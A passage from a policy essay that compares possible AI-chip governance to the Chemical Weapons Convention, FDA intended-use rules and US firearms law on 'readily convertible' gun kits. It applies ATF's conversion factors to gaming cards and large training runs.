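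An AI treaty could follow the same plan by prohibiting certain uses of any computer and listing the chips that owners must declare. The condition about quantity would work well for chips. If a weather service needs 200 H100s for its forecasts and has 20,000, an inspector can doubt the declared purpose without measuring any workloads.

The likeness is weaker on proof. Nerve agents break down into recognizable substances that laboratories can find in soil or blood, whereas a chip that trained a forbidden model looks the same as one that didn't. A chip can also return to lawful work the next day, while a chemical weapon can be used only once. The convention's schedules can stay nearly unchanged for decades because they list old agents such as sarin, which dates from the 1930s. A list of chips by name would be out of date within two years, so drafters would have to list performance levels and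 still revise them. The convention's inspectors visit about 240 industrial sites in a normal year, which would be enough for the largest data centers but not for every small cluster. An H100 has far more lawful buyers than sarin, which makes it closer to phosgene, a chemical the convention tracks in large quantities and otherwise leaves to industry.

### Medical products and what the maker claims

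US law treats a product as a medical device if it is intended to diagnose, treat or prevent disease, or to affect the body in certain other ways. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) looks for the maker's intent in labels, advertisements, statements by sales staff, the product's design and how the company distributes it.

Marketing can therefore change the legal status of nearly identical hardware. The Apple Watch Series 6, released in 2020, had a heart-rhythm feature that the FDA had authorized as a medical device. It also measured blood oxygen, but Apple offered that feature for fitness and wellness and stated that it was not for medical use, so it didn't seek authorization. Makers of laboratory chemicals can similarly label a product "for research use only", and some laboratories then use it to test patients.

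BIS applies a related test to slower chips, asking whether the maker designed or marketed them for data centers. Under the FDA's rules, as amended in 2021, a product doesn't acquire a new intended use merely because its maker knows that doctors prescribe it for an unapproved use. Similarly, Nvidia's knowledge that people train models on gaming cards wouldn't by itself make those cards data-center products.

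A chipmaker can influence the result of such a test more easily than a drug company can. Patients, doctors and insurers can't judge a pill by looking at it, so a company that makes no medical claims will sell few pills. An AI company can learn how good a card is by running its own model on it for an hour, even if the card is marketed only for games. A test based on marketing alone would therefore be nearly useless for chips, so it matters that BIS also considers design. BIS could follow the FDA further by considering distribution. A maker that ships thousands of "gaming" cards to data centers and sends engineers to help install them has shown its intent, even if it advertises the cards only for games.

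Medical use also leaves evidence that computing use does not, such as prescriptions, patient records and injury reports. This evidence lets the FDA discover a new use of a drug years after approval. A new use for a graphics card can spread in days through a software download, with no record of who adopted it.

### Firearms and objects one step from a gun

Firearms law covers some objects that cannot yet fire. The Gun Control Act of 1968 applies to any weapon that fires by means of an explosive or that "may readily be converted" to do so. In 2022, the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF) applied the act to kits that buyers assembled into guns at home. Sellers had treated the kits as parts and sold them without serial numbers or background checks. ATF's rule listed eight factors for deciding what "readily" means, including time, expertise and expense.

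The Supreme Court upheld the rule by seven votes to two in *Bondi v. VanDerStok* in March 2025. Justice Gorsuch noted in his opinion that a person who had never seen one popular kit turned it into a working gun in 21 minutes with common tools. The ruling is narrow because the challengers had attacked the rule as a whole, so the Court only had to find that the act covers some kits. It accepted that others might be too incomplete, and it set no maximum time for completing a kit. In 1973, an appeals court applying a similar phrase in the law on machine guns accepted a conversion that took an eight-hour day in an equipped machine shop.

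Suppose a law covered any hardware that someone could readily convert to AI training. The table applies ATF's factors to two cases. The first is an RTX 5090 gaming card, and the second is a training run of 10^24 operations, the limit in MIRI's draft treaty, on a cluster like the one at Tsinghua University.

| Factor | Fine-tuning a small model | A run of 10^24 operations |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Minutes to install software | About 20 months with 96 cards |
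| Ease | Simple | Hard, because the cluster must keep running |
| Expertise | A capable student | A skilled team |
| Equipment | An ordinary PC | Servers, networking and cooling |
| Availability of parts | Nothing to add | 95 more cards, on general sale |
| Expense | Almost none | About $450,000 in computing |
| Scope of the change to the card | None | None |
| Feasibility without damage | Yes | Yes |

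The card easily passes for small models and probably fails for the large run, though a company with more cards could finish sooner. Whether the law covers the card depends almost entirely on which use it names, since a law about "AI training" would cover every modern gaming card, while one about large training runs would cover no single card.

The standard is even less helpful for data-center chips. Since an H100 can switch to training in minutes, an official would have to treat it as a training chip whatever it was doing. For programmable hardware, asking what an owner could readily do is the same as asking what the chip can do, and officials could settle that with less argument by using a physical limit. The factors would help more with the draft treaty's undefined phrase "effectively repurposed". The treaty's annex could set a maximum cost and time for the conversion, and apply both limits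 to a cluster rather than a chip.

Firearms law can apply to each object separately because one gun can kill, while gaming cards matter only in large numbers. Makers sell tens of millions of graphics cards a year, far more than the 19,000 or more untraceable guns that police sent to the federal government for tracing in 2021. Turning a kit into a gun also requires cutting or drilling, which leaves marks that an examiner can find. Running software on a card doesn't physically change it, and the owner can delete the software afterward.

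A gun kit also stays about as easy to finish as it was when sold, apart from better instructions, but a graphics card can become much easier to use for training. This happened when programmers found ways to reduce the delays between cards. A card that wasn't readily convertible at launch could therefore become so two years later, even if neither its maker nor its owner had changed anything.
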